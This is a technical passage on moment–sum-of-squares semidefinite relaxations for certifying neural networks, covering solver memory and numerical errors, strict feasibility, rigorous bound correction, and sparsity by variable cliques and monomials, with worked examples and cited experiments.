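Interior-point methods need far more memory than the moment matrix takes up. Each iteration solves a dense linear system whose matrix, the Newton matrix, has one row and one column per unknown. Most modern general-purpose solvers take the moments as the unknowns, according to *Optimization Techniques in Quantum Information* (2025). The last column of the table gives the size of the Newton matrix in that case, at eight bytes per entry. A machine with 96 gigabytes of memory can hold it for up to about 37 variables, for example 25 inputs and 12 neurons.

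Time grows even faster, because factorising the Newton matrix takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of its size. One iteration at order d therefore takes on the order of n⁶ᵈ operations. For n = 100 at order two, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹, or more than a month per iteration at 10¹³ operations per second.

At order one, the same reasoning gives n⁶ time and n⁴ memory. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) quotes these rates and estimates that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory. These rates apply when every entry of the matrix P is an unknown, but a solver can instead use one unknown per constraint. The first-order program for the 1,284-variable network has fewer than 3,000 constraints, so its Newton matrix would fit in 100 megabytes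 with such a solver.

This alternative does not help at order two, because it requires extra equations to make all entries that represent the same moment equal. With 80 variables, there are 3,586,680 of these equations, compared with 1,929,501 moments.

Gradient-based solvers avoid the Newton matrix. The solver in *A Low-rank Augmented Lagrangian Method for Polyhedral–SDP and Moment-SOS Relaxations* (Hou, Tang and Toh, 2025) also writes the moment matrix as RRᵀ, where R has few columns, and stores only R during most of the computation. On a workstation with 96 gigabytes of memory, it took about six minutes to solve the order-two relaxation of a random quartic problem in 80 variables on a sphere. The relaxation had 3.6 million constraints and a moment matrix with 3,321 rows.

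Inequalities make such problems much harder, since each one adds a localizing matrix. For a problem with only 21 non-negative variables, the same solver took 31 minutes at order two, and the standard package GloptiPoly took 107 minutes. A ReLU network has one or two inequalities per input and at least two per neuron, so it resembles this problem more than the previous one.

Solvers can handle much larger matrices in special cases. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that the low-rank solver cuLoRADS handles certain semidefinite programs with 170 million rows within minutes. For neural networks, practical work either stays at order one or splits the problem into smaller matrices, as Yang and colleagues did for binary networks with 1,784 variables.

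### When the solver's number is wrong

High-degree monomials can differ greatly in size. If a hidden neuron's output ranges from 0 to 10, its fourth power ranges from 0 to 10,000. For a uniform distribution on this interval, the moment matrix for 1, x and x² has a condition number (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) of about 21,000. Rescaling the variable to the interval from −1 to 1 reduces this to 14. The scale factors come from interval bounds on the neurons. At higher orders, rescaling is not enough, because the powers of x become nearly dependent even on [−1, 1]. Orthogonal polynomials, such as Chebyshev polynomials, are then a better basis.

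*Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies* (Kočvara, 2026) compared two standard solvers, MOSEK and CSDP, with a solver that used about four times their precision. One test problem was to minimise 1 − x² subject to (1 − x²)³ ≥ 0. The true minimum is 0, and *Solving Stengle's Example in Rational Arithmetic* proved that the exact lower bound at order d is −1/(d(d − 2)).

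At order 11 the exact bound is −0.0101, but MOSEK returned −0.0153, and some other solvers reported success but returned a wrong value. At order 45 MOSEK's value was almost eight times too large in magnitude. The computed bounds still formed a smooth curve, so on a plot they would appear to converge at a rate of about 1/d, when the true rate is 1/d². On another problem, the values stopped improving and fluctuated.

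Most of these errors made the bounds looser but not invalid. A more serious error occurred when Kočvara minimised (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²) over the square [−1, 1]². The minimum is again 0, but at order 30 one of the two objective values from CSDP was +1.8 × 10⁻⁷. This is not a valid lower bound, and a verifier that accepted it would have wrongly certified that the polynomial is positive throughout the square.

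In these tests, the standard solvers were correct to at least four digits up to order four. High degree is unlikely to be the main numerical problem for networks, because even order two usually takes too much computation. But even at low orders, solvers stop at approximate solutions, which satisfy the equations only up to a tolerance and whose matrices may have slightly negative eigenvalues. These errors also affect the rank test for exactness. In one of Kočvara's examples, the moment matrix appeared to have rank 18 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ but rank 6 at 10⁻¹⁶.

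### Strict feasibility

The moment program is strictly feasible if some solution makes every matrix positive definite and every scalar inequality strict. Interior-point methods move through such solutions, so they become unstable when none exist.

A neuron that is always inactive gives the simplest example. If its output has lower and upper bounds of zero, the quadratic interval constraint becomes z² ≤ 0. The moment program then forces L(z²) = 0, so its matrix has a zero on the diagonal and cannot be positive definite. Suppose we maximise z. A certificate of the bound γ requires

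γ − z + cz²

to be a sum of squares for some c ≥ 0, which holds exactly when 4cγ ≥ 1. Proving γ = 10⁻⁶ takes a multiplier of 250,000, and no multiplier proves the true maximum of 0. The two sides of the hierarchy have the same optimal value, but no optimal certificate exists, and the multipliers grow without limit as the solver approaches it.

### Interior-point vanishing in deep networks

In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that the first-order relaxation runs into this difficulty as networks get deeper. For each problem, they computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix P can take. Strict feasibility requires this value to be positive.

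The experiments used ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, with five networks and ten images at each depth. All neurons with an upper bound of zero were removed, and the programs were solved with 512-bit arithmetic. The average value fell from 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ with four, 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ with six and 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers, the solver finished only 18% of the problems, and the average was slightly negative. With sixteen layers, it finished none. Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

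The exact value cannot be negative, because every real input gives a feasible P. The negative averages are therefore numerical errors, and the experiment cannot distinguish zero from a positive value near 10⁻¹⁰. If all neurons are undecided, a strictly feasible solution exists at every depth, unless some nontrivial linear combination of 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs is zero on the whole box. We obtain this solution by averaging qqᵀ over random inputs, where q lists these quantities. For such networks, the interior usually becomes extremely thin but does not disappear, although this hardly makes a difference to a solver with ordinary precision.

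Ueda and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations, and neither fully accounts for the effect of depth. The first is that inactive neurons put a zero on the diagonal. They add that no fast method can find all such neurons in advance. But this explanation holds only if the constraints contain an upper bound of exactly zero, and their preprocessing removes the neurons with that bound.

The second is a theorem that limits the smallest eigenvalue of P by

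(1 + Tᵢ)·‖w̃‖²,

where w̃ contains the bias and incoming weights of any one neuron and Tᵢ bounds the sum of the squared activations in the layer before it. A neuron with tiny weights therefore forces a tiny eigenvalue. However, Tᵢ grows with depth unless the weights are small, which makes the limit weaker in deeper layers. Rescaling the weights to remove small rows also had little effect in the experiments.

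With eight layers, removing the interval bounds on hidden neurons raised the average value from 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, while removing the ReLU equations raised it only to 3.8 × 10⁻⁹. Ueda and colleagues nevertheless identify both types of constraint as causes.

They then tested five remedies on full-size MNIST images with a standard-precision solver, again with 50 problems per depth. A problem counted as solved if the two objective values differed by less than 10⁻⁶. The table shows the percentage solved. LayerSDP is an earlier method that adds linear constraints to the original relaxation. Every method solved at least 98% of the problems for networks with up to six layers.

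| Method | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original relaxation | 98 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| LayerSDP | 82 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop interval bounds on hidden neurons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Allow an error of 0.01 in each ReLU equation | 100 | 100 | 78 | 24 |
| Replace ReLU by a region bounded by a leaky ReLU | 82 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale the matrix by the neurons' upper bounds | 88 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
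| Scale the weights | 88 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Across all depths, the original relaxation failed on 144 of 350 problems. Dropping the interval bounds leaves only 17 unsolved.

On problems that all methods could solve, dropping the interval bounds loosened the result only slightly, whereas allowing errors in the ReLU equations loosened it considerably. Ueda and colleagues' conclusion that the interval bounds are harmful and bring no benefit is too general, because the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues certified few images without such bounds. Ueda and colleagues also averaged differences in objective value, mostly on shallow networks, and did not count certified images.

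They also tested four networks from earlier work, with one instance each, to show that the problem affects established benchmarks, but the evidence is weak. Two of the three two-layer networks had values of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, both larger than the average for the small two-layer networks that caused no trouble. The other two values were negative and so consist mainly of solver error.

### Strict feasibility at order two

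The proofs and experiments by Ueda and colleagues all concern the first-order relaxation. At order two, strict feasibility fails for ReLU networks of any depth in the standard encoding. Let h = z(z − v) be the polynomial in a ReLU equation. Since h has degree two, its coefficients form a vector c with cᵀMc = L(h²), where M is the moment matrix. The order-two conditions include L(h²) = 0, so M is never positive definite. The localizing matrix for z ≥ 0 is singular too, because z(z − v)² is a multiple of h.

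Here we know the cause in advance and can remove it. We replace z² by zv everywhere and delete the redundant rows, as we did when reducing the running example's matrix from 15 rows to 11. *Duality attainment and strict feasibility of the generalized moment problem* (2026) describes such reduced relaxations on a smaller basis of monomials. Hou and colleagues keep all the rows but impose the resulting linear relations directly on the factor R. General methods for restoring strict feasibility, known as facial reduction, may require solving additional semidefinite programs that can themselves be unstable, so Ueda and colleagues did not try them.

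### From solver output to a rigorous bound

An approximate certificate can still prove a slightly weaker bound if all variables have known limits. Suppose we have scaled them to [−1, 1], and the solver returns a bound γ and a Gram matrix Q with N rows. Its certificate may have two defects. The two sides of the identity may differ by a small polynomial r, and Q may have a smallest eigenvalue of −δ instead of zero. Every monomial lies between −1 and 1, so r is at least −R, where R is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For the same reason, the expression vᵀQv, where v is the vector of monomials, is at least −δN. Therefore

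f ≤ γ + R + δN

holds everywhere on the input set. Gram matrices that multiply constraints need a similar correction, multiplied by the largest value of the constraint.

To make the result rigorous, we compute R and δ with interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with an interval that is certain to contain the exact one. Yang and colleagues recommend this for binary networks. They had to add a safety margin of 10⁻⁷ around the jump of the sign function for the exact solver they used as a comparison.

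The correction grows with the size of the matrix. If δ = 10⁻⁶, it adds 0.005 for the 5,151 rows of a 100-variable problem at order two, but 0.83 for 826,255 rows, which could exceed the margin we want to certify. The correction can also be negligible. In Azuma and colleagues' certificate for a pair of neurons, the mismatch is at most 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ per coefficient. A degree-four polynomial in the pair's five variables has 126 coefficients, and no monomial exceeds 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 over the variables' range. If the Gram matrices are positive semidefinite, the total error is therefore below 10⁻⁵, and the certificate proves a bound of 4.50001 for the pair.

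Dathathri and colleagues built the eigenvalue correction into their solver for the first-order relaxation. Any non-negative multipliers for the constraints then give a valid bound, so the solver can stop at any time. Loss of strict feasibility may slow the solver but cannot invalidate the bound. The solver never stores the matrix, and its memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

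During the optimisation, Dathathri and colleagues estimate the smallest eigenvalue with the Lanczos method, which takes 0.2 seconds per iteration on a large convolutional network. This estimate can lie above the true eigenvalue, which would make the correction too small. For the final bound, they therefore compute a full eigendecomposition, which takes about five minutes. Strictly speaking, the final bound also requires bounds on the rounding errors in this eigendecomposition.

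### A small correction

The first-order bound for the Lipschitz constant in the running example, 1 + √2 ≈ 2.4142, shows how the correction works. With v = (1, t₁, t₂, s₁, s₂), a certificate is a positive semidefinite matrix Q whose off-diagonal entries are fixed by the objective t₁ + C/2. The entry for 1 and t₁ is −½, those for t₁s₁, t₁s₂ and t₂s₁ are −¼, and the entry for t₂s₂ is +¼. All others are zero. The diagonal entries are free, and since all four variables have squares of at most 1, their sum is the bound. The optimal diagonal is approximately

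(0.5, 0.85355, 0.35355, 0.35355, 0.35355).

Suppose the solver returns the values (0.5, 0.85, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35), given to only two decimals. Their sum is 2.40, which is lower than any bound the first-order relaxation can prove. The smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix is about −0.00355. Adding 0.0036 to each of the five diagonal entries makes the matrix positive semidefinite and raises the bound to 2.40 + 5 × 0.0036 = 2.418. This bound is rigorous and only 0.004 above the optimum.

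Rational rounding can do better. It replaces the entries of Q by nearby fractions that satisfy the identity exactly, then checks in exact arithmetic that Q is positive semidefinite. Here we round the diagonal up to

(0.5, 0.8536, 0.3536, 0.3536, 0.3536),

whose sum is 2.4144. To check the matrix, we eliminate s₁ and s₂, which subtracts 0.125/0.3536 < 0.35351 from the diagonal entries for t₁ and t₂. The entry for t₂ remains positive. The remaining block for 1 and t₁ has diagonal entries of 0.5 and more than 0.50009, with −0.5 off the diagonal, so its determinant is positive as well. This proves the bound 2.4144 without any floating-point arithmetic.

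Rounding the diagonal down would have failed, because the optimal Q has zero eigenvalues and reducing its diagonal even slightly can make them negative. Rational rounding therefore usually starts from a γ slightly above the optimum, where Q can be positive definite.

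## Splitting the problem by groups of variables

At order two, the dense moment matrix has a row for every product of two variables, even when the variables are neurons in distant layers that never appear in the same constraint. We can leave out most of these products if the problem has correlative sparsity, which means that every constraint and every term of the objective involves only a small group of variables.

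### The variable graph

To find the groups, we draw a graph with one node per variable and join two variables if they appear in the same constraint or in the same monomial of the objective. Waki, Kim and colleagues introduced this graph in *Sums of Squares and Semidefinite Programming Relaxations for Polynomial Optimization Problems with Structured Sparsity* (2006). A clique is a set of variables that are all joined to one another, and it is maximal if no other variable is joined to all of them.

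In the running example with four signs, we maximise t₁ + C/2, where C = t₁s₁ + t₁s₂ + t₂s₁ − t₂s₂. Each constraint contains a single variable, so only the four products in C create edges. The graph is the cycle t₁–s₁–t₂–s₂–t₁, and its maximal cliques are the four edges.

The method needs a chordal graph, in which every cycle of four or more nodes has a chord. A chord is an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours on the cycle. If the graph is not chordal, we add edges until it is, and call the result a chordal extension. Adding the edge t₁–t₂ to the example gives two triangles, so the maximal cliques become {t₁, t₂, s₁} and {t₁, t₂, s₂}.

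Small cliques are best, but finding the extension whose largest clique is as small as possible is NP-hard. Waki and colleagues use a heuristic from sparse linear algebra that repeatedly removes a variable with the fewest neighbours and joins those neighbours to one another, until no variables remain. In the example, removing s₁ joins t₁ to t₂.

The maximal cliques of a chordal graph have the running intersection property, meaning we can order them so that the variables each clique shares with earlier cliques all lie in a single earlier one. This property always holds when there are only two cliques.

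### The sparse hierarchy

At order d, the sparse hierarchy has one moment matrix per clique, with rows indexed by the monomials of degree at most d in that clique's variables. Each constraint belongs to a clique that contains all its variables, and its localizing matrix uses only that clique's variables. The matrices are linked because a moment such as L(t₁t₂) is the same unknown in every matrix where it occurs.

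In the sum-of-squares hierarchy, the certificate becomes a sum of smaller certificates, one per clique, whose multipliers may use only the variables of that clique. Every sparse certificate is also a dense one, so its bound is valid, but the sparse bound can be looser than the dense bound of the same order.

Waki and colleagues obtained good bounds in experiments but had no guarantee that the bounds converge to the true optimum. Lasserre (2006), in *Convergent SDP-Relaxations in Polynomial Optimization with Sparsity*, proved convergence when the cliques have the running intersection property and each clique has a constraint that bounds the sum of the squares of its variables.

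The second condition affects how we encode networks. A clique that contains only hidden neurons does not include the input box constraints, so we cannot derive bounds layer by layer inside it as we did earlier. We instead add interval bounds on the hidden neurons as constraints.

### The running example in two blocks

The dense order-two certificate for the running example contains the square (2 − C)². This is not allowed in the sparse hierarchy, because C contains both s₁ and s₂, which no longer share a clique. We can replace this square by two others. Let

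g = (1 − s₁t₁)(1 − s₁t₂) and h = (1 − s₂t₁)(1 + s₂t₂).

Whenever all four variables are ±1,

2 − t₁ − C/2 = ½(1 − t₁)² + ⅛g² + ⅛h².

To check this, note that (1 − s₁t₁)² = 2(1 − s₁t₁), and the same holds for the other factors, so g² = 4g and h² = 4h. Expanding the products gives

g = 1 − s₁t₁ − s₁t₂ + t₁t₂ and h = 1 − s₂t₁ + s₂t₂ − t₁t₂.

Their sum is 2 − C, so the last two squares contribute 1 − C/2, and the first square contributes 1 − t₁.

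The polynomial g uses only variables from the first clique and h only variables from the second, so the sparse relaxation also gives the exact value of 2 at order two. Each moment matrix has 7 rows, for the constant, three variables and their three products, compared with 11 for the dense matrix. The number of different moments falls from 16 to 12 because the four that contain s₁s₂ are dropped.

The term t₁t₂, which appears in neither the objective nor the constraints, has opposite signs in g and h. It lets one clique's part of the certificate compensate for the other's. Nie, Qu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Characterization for Tightness of the Sparse Moment-SOS Hierarchy* that exactness always depends on such an exchange. Let γ be the true optimum. If the sum-of-squares program attains its optimum, the sparse relaxation is exact at order d if and only if we can write γ − f as a sum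 of polynomials, one per clique, each with its own order-d certificate.

### Why the extra edge matters

Nie and Demmel (2006), in *Sparse SOS Relaxations for Minimizing Functions that are Summations of Small Polynomials*, skip the chordal extension and use the groups of variables from the original problem. This takes less computation when the extension would create much larger cliques, and in their experiments on random polynomials the bound often equalled the dense one. But without the running intersection property, the bound may not converge to the true optimum.

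We maximise C alone and use the four edges of the cycle as groups. Let each variable be 1 or −1 with probability ½, with t₁ = s₁, t₁ = s₂ and t₂ = s₁ in the first three pairs, and t₂ = −s₂ in the fourth. Each pair then has a genuine probability distribution, and the pairs agree on the distribution of each single variable, so their averages satisfy the conditions at every order. They give C = 4, although the maximum is 2. No distribution of all four variables produces these pairs, because the first three equalities imply t₂ = s₂. If we add the edge t₁–t₂, the identity 2 − C = ¼g² + ¼h² proves the correct bound at order two.

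This problem also comes from a network. The running example can be written as f(x) = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|). Subtracting x₁ leaves max(|x₁|, |x₂|), whose Lipschitz constant is 1, half the maximum of C. The relaxation with four pairs gives 2 at every order.

For the original objective, t₁ + C/2, the four pairs happen to be enough at order two, because each product in the Krivine certificate from the section on the hierarchy contains one t and one s. But at order one, the pairs allow a value of at least 2.598, compared with 2.414 for the dense relaxation.

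### No loss at order one

If the graph is chordal, splitting a quadratic problem by cliques does not change its first-order bound. *Exploiting Sparsity in SDP Relaxation for Sensor Network Localization* cites this as a known result. The vector description of the first-order relaxation shows why it holds.

In the running example, a positive semidefinite matrix for the first clique gives vectors for 1, t₁, t₂ and s₁, and the matrix for the second gives vectors for 1, t₁, t₂ and s₂. The two versions of 1, t₁ and t₂ have the same inner products, so we can rotate the second set of vectors until its versions coincide with those in the first. The inner products of all five vectors then form a complete positive semidefinite matrix. The only new entry, P[s₁s₂], appears in neither the objective nor the constraints, so this matrix is feasible for the dense relaxation and has the same value. With more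 cliques, the running intersection property lets us attach them one at a time in the same way.

The first-order certificate for 1 + √2 already has this form. Its squares contain t₁ alone, s₁ with t₁ and t₂, and s₂ with t₁ and t₂, so each square's variables lie in a single clique.

Because the values are equal, conditions that make the split relaxation exact also make the dense one exact. *Local-to-Global Exactness of SDP Relaxations for Sparse QCQPs* (Kojima, Kim and Arima, 2026) uses this to derive the exactness of the whole relaxation from smaller semidefinite programs, one for each clique.

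### What the split can lose at higher orders

Rotating the vectors still produces a complete positive semidefinite matrix at order two, but it may not be a moment matrix. In the running example, the entries at (row t₁s₁, column t₂s₂) and (row t₂s₁, column t₁s₂) both stand for t₁t₂s₁s₂. The dense relaxation requires these entries to be equal, but the rotation does not ensure this. Nie and Demmel report an example in which the sparse bound is strictly weaker than the dense one even after a chordal extension.

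We can see the loss in a problem with three variables. Let s be a sign, let −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and let z = |y|, which we encode as

z − y ≥ 0, z + y ≥ 0 and (z − y)(z + y) = 0.

We maximise sy − z. The true maximum is 0, because sy is at most |y|. The variable graph is the path s–y–z, so it is chordal, and its cliques are {s, y} and {y, z}.

With the constraint 1 − y² ≥ 0, the first-order bound is 1 with or without the split. At order two, the dense relaxation is exact because

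z − sy = ¼(1 + s)²(z − y) + ¼(1 − s)²(z + y) + ½z(1 − s²).

The first two terms multiply constraints on y and z by squares containing s, which the sparse hierarchy forbids. A sparse certificate of the bound γ must instead have two parts that share only y,

γ − sy + z = [q(y) − sy] + [γ + z − q(y)],

for some polynomial q. The first part is non-negative for both signs only if q(y) ≥ |y|. The second requires q(y) ≤ |y| + γ. So q must stay within a strip of height γ above the graph of |y|. With γ = 0 it would have to equal |y|, which is not a polynomial, so the sparse relaxation is not exact at any finite order.

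At order two, q has degree at most four. The best approximation of |y| by such a polynomial has an error of about 0.0676, so γ must be at least twice that, or 0.135. For large d, the known error of the best approximation implies that the bound is at least about 0.28/d. Lasserre's theorem still applies, so the bound converges to 0.

Networks can behave similarly, since the best value the later layers can achieve is a piecewise linear function of an earlier layer's outputs. An exact sparse certificate has to use a polynomial in those outputs to separate the contributions of the earlier and later parts of the network.

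### Finite cliques and tests for exactness

Nie and colleagues prove that the sparse hierarchy is exact at a finite order if the running intersection property holds and each clique's equations, taken alone, have finitely many solutions. Kinks are not a problem in this case, because a polynomial can match any function on finitely many points.

If every variable is a sign and the largest clique has κ variables, the bound is exact at order κ. At that order, the moments of each clique determine a probability distribution over its combinations of signs. We can join these into a distribution over all the variables by drawing the first clique and then adding the others in order, drawing their new variables conditionally on the ones already drawn. For the running example, this guarantees exactness at order three, whereas the corresponding dense result guarantees it at order four. The result does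 not apply to a binary network with continuous inputs, because its first clique contains those inputs.

The rank test for exactness also has a sparse version. Nie and colleagues note that earlier results required the moment matrices of the overlaps between cliques to have rank one. The running example fails this condition when the solver averages over all four maximisers, because the overlap {t₁, t₂} then takes the values (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its matrix has rank two. Both clique matrices have rank three.

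*On Finite Convergence and Minimizer Extraction in Moment Relaxations with Correlative Sparsity* (Fantuzzi and Fuentes, 2025) replaces this requirement with the running intersection property and a flatness condition on certain moment matrices. Its algorithm finds at least as many optimal points as the smallest rank of the moment matrices. In the running example, combining points from the two cliques when those points agree on t₁ and t₂ recovers all four maximisers.

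### Adjacent layers as cliques

In a fully connected network, the constraints for a neuron contain its own output and all outputs of the previous layer, so they connect all neurons of the previous layer to one another and to that neuron. The next layer's constraints likewise connect all neurons in that neuron's layer to one another. Each pair of adjacent layers therefore forms a clique, and consecutive cliques overlap in one layer. The graph is already chordal, and the chain of cliques has the running intersection property.

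The last hidden layer is an exception if the objective is linear in its outputs. Its neurons then share no constraints, so each forms a separate clique with the previous layer. Newton and Papachristodoulou treat the network's output as an extra layer and obtain ℓ + 1 cliques for a network with ℓ hidden layers.

Replacing the output z of an always active neuron by v simplifies the network but can destroy the chain, because it brings the previous layer's variables into the next layer's constraints, which then join three layers instead of two. Newton and Papachristodoulou preserve the chain by keeping z and adding the equation z − v = 0. A skip connection, which feeds a layer's output directly into a layer further on, enlarges the cliques for the same reason.

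Convolutional layers give a sparser graph because each neuron depends only on a small patch of its input, but the chordal extension adds many edges. If neighbouring pixels of a 28 × 28 image share constraints, the graph contains a 28 × 28 grid, and every chordal extension of that grid has a clique of at least 29 variables.

### Depth is cheap and width is expensive

A network with 100 fully connected layers of 10 neurons, counting the input as a layer, has 1,000 variables. Its dense order-two matrix has 501,501 rows. Splitting the problem gives 99 cliques of 20 variables, each needing a matrix with 231 rows. This reduces the number of moments from about 42 billion to 953,876.

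Two of these moments interact directly only if they belong to the same clique, so almost all entries of the Newton matrix are zero. Stored in full, the matrix would still be too large, at about 7 terabytes. A sparse solver can instead eliminate the moments of one clique after another, and each step affects only the next clique in the chain. At 10¹³ operations per second, one iteration takes on the order of 12 seconds. *Complexity of chordal conversion* gives a general condition under which an interior-point iteration on a split program takes time linear in the size of the problem.

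Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the time and memory. Going from 10 to 20 neurons per layer multiplies the time by about 2,000, because the work per clique grows with the cube of its number of moments. The table shows the size of one clique at order two. The last column gives the memory for that clique's dense block of the Newton matrix.

| Neurons per layer | Variables per clique | Rows | Moments | Newton block |
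|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 66 | 1,001 | 8 MB |
| 10 | 20 | 231 | 10,626 | 0.9 GB |
| 20 | 40 | 861 | 135,751 | 147 GB |
| 50 | 100 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 | 169 TB |

A wide input layer is enough to make the problem too large. If the first hidden layer has 10 neurons and the input is a 784-pixel image, the first clique has 794 variables and its matrix has 316,410 rows. In the Lipschitz problem with one hidden layer, even the smallest groups that fit the constraints contain one derivative and all the inputs, so Chen and colleagues also rule out the second-order sparse hierarchy for real networks. The objective joins every tᵢ to every derivative, which makes the cliques even larger. Their partial relaxation, described in a later section, therefore treats separately the constraints that break the sparsity pattern.

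### Convergence rates

Lasserre's theorem gives no speed of convergence. Korda, Magron and Ríos-Zertuche (2024), in *Convergence rates for sums-of-squares hierarchies with correlative sparsity*, proved the first rates for the sparse hierarchy. The exponents depend on the size κ of the largest clique, while the total number of variables n affects only the constants. For Schmüdgen certificates on the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, the error at order d is at most of order

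1/d^(2/(κ+3)).

For Putinar certificates on more general sets, it is at most of order

1/d^(1/(3κ+13)),

provided that the active constraints have linearly independent gradients.

To overcome the difficulty from the example with |y|, the proof treats the best value of one clique as a function of the variables that clique shares with the others. This function can have kinks, but its rate of change is bounded, so a polynomial of high enough degree approximates it closely. The function f stays strictly below the bound γ that the certificate has to prove, and this gap leaves room for the approximation error.

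These rates are slower than the dense ones, but each order takes much less computation. Korda and colleagues compare the matrix sizes needed to reach an error ε as ε tends to zero, using a dense rate of 1/d². The sparse hierarchy needs smaller matrices if n > κ(κ + 3) in the first case and if n > κ(6κ + 26) in the second. For layers of 10 neurons, κ is 20 and the thresholds are 460 and 2,920 variables. A network with 100 such layers has 1,000 variables, so it exceeds only the first threshold. The newer dense rate of 1/d⁴ would double both thresholds.

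Like the dense rates, these rates do not help in choosing an order for a network. With κ = 20, halving the guaranteed error requires an order about 2,900 times higher under the first rate and about 10²² times higher under the second. The second rate also does not apply to the standard ReLU encoding, whose gradients are linearly dependent. Korda and colleagues' general theorem allows dependent gradients, but for a Łojasiewicz exponent of two and κ = 20, the order needed for its guarantee grows as 1/ε raised to a power of nearly 250.

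### Experiments on random networks

Newton and Papachristodoulou tested the sparse hierarchy on untrained ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks with weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They also split the matrices further by monomials, a method the next section explains, and solved the programs with MOSEK on a four-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Their settings specify the degree of the multipliers, not the relaxation order. Multiplying the quadratic ReLU equation by a constant gives a certificate of degree two, which corresponds to order one, while multiplying it by a quadratic gives degree four, which corresponds to order two. Their "second order" setting therefore matches order two as defined here, but their "minimum order" setting, which uses multipliers of degree zero, matches order one.

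One test used two neurons per layer and increased the number of layers. In the 2022 preprint, Newton and Papachristodoulou stopped enlarging a network once solving took more than 1,000 seconds. The 2023 journal version compares more methods, including two first-order relaxations: DeepSDP, which does not exploit sparsity, and LayerSDP, which does. For ReLU networks, the sparse method with constant multipliers handled deeper networks than either relaxation. With quadratic multipliers, it scaled about as well as they did.

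A second test fixed the depth at 100 layers and increased the width. The version without sparsity exceeded the time limit with more than two neurons per layer. With constant multipliers, the sparse version again scaled better than DeepSDP and LayerSDP. The preprint also reports a repeat of the depth test with eight neurons per layer. There the sparse method with quadratic multipliers scaled poorly on ReLU networks, as we would expect from the growth of the cliques.

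To measure accuracy, Newton and Papachristodoulou bounded the set of possible outputs of a ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and five layers of eight neurons. Constant multipliers gave the same bounds as DeepSDP, in line with the equivalence at order one. LayerSDP also gave these bounds, so its additional linear constraints did not tighten them on this network. Quadratic multipliers gave nearly exact bounds but took 688 seconds, compared with 3.3 for constant multipliers, 3.9 for DeepSDP and 15.5 for LayerSDP.

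Quadratic multipliers were too computationally demanding for a network with five layers of 25 sigmoid neurons. This is consistent with the clique sizes, because two such layers contain 50 variables, and without the further splitting one clique's block of the Newton matrix would take up 0.8 terabytes. Constant multipliers still gave tighter bounds than α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines fast linear bounds with case splitting, but took 71 seconds compared with 39. On a tanh network with twelve layers of five neurons, quadratic multipliers were feasible again and gave tighter bounds than α-β-CROWN, but took 462 seconds compared with 208.

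These results show that the split makes order two feasible for deep, narrow networks, but they give little information about trained classifiers. The accuracy tests used networks with only two inputs, which do not have the large first clique that an image creates. Random weights can also make a problem unusually easy. In the preprint's test of a sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons, the outputs shrank almost to a single point, leaving hardly any variation to bound. Newton and Papachristodoulou list tests on real networks as future work.

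## Splitting the matrices by monomials

Inside a clique, the order-two moment matrix still has a row for every product of two variables, although many of these products don't appear in the problem. A problem with few distinct monomials has term sparsity, which lets us split its matrices further by grouping monomials instead of variables. *TSSOS* (Wang, Magron and Lasserre, 2019) turned this idea into a hierarchy of relaxations for constrained problems.

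### Building the blocks

For a fixed relaxation order d, the method starts with a list of all monomials in the objective and the constraints. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a graph with one node for each row of the moment matrix, that is, for each monomial of degree at most d.
2. Join two monomials if their product is on the list or is a perfect square. Squares count because their moments lie on the diagonal of the matrix, so they are always in use.
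3. Extend the graph, either by joining all monomials in the same connected component or by adding just enough edges to make the graph chordal.
4. Read off the blocks, which are the components in the first case and the maximal cliques in the second. Only these blocks have to be positive semidefinite.
5. Add the product of every joined pair to the list and return to step 2.

Each localizing matrix has its own graph, in which we join two monomials if their product, multiplied by some term of the matrix's constraint, is on the list.

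The number of passes, called the sparse order k, is a second index. Raising k or d never makes the bound worse, and for fixed d the graphs stop changing after finitely many passes. In the certificate, each square may use monomials from only one block. As with cliques, the bound remains valid under this restriction, even if we stop after the first pass.

### Sign symmetries

We first maximise C = t₁s₁ + t₁s₂ + t₂s₁ − t₂s₂ alone over four signs. Order two has 11 monomials, and we replace squares by 1 before comparing products. The constant 1 connects to each of the four products in C, and so do t₁t₂ and s₁s₂, because t₁t₂ times t₁s₁, for example, equals t₂s₁. These seven monomials form one component. The four variables form another, the cycle t₁–s₁–t₂–s₂. The first pass therefore gives blocks of 7 and 4 rows, and further passes change nothing.

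This split doesn't change the bound, because flipping the signs of all four variables changes neither C nor the constraints. If we flip the signs in a feasible pseudo-average, we get another feasible one with the same value. The average of the two is also feasible, and all its moments of odd degree are zero. The entries that link the seven even monomials to the four odd ones are moments of odd degree, so we can leave them out. This reduces the number of different moments from 16 to 8.

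A sign symmetry is a set of variables whose signs we can flip together without changing any monomial in the problem. Wang and colleagues prove that the version with full components always ends with the blocks determined by the sign symmetries, where two monomials share a block exactly when every symmetry changes the sign of both or of neither. Earlier passes can give smaller blocks, which is why *Sparse Polynomial Matrix Optimization* (2024) describes term sparsity as a refinement of symmetry reduction.

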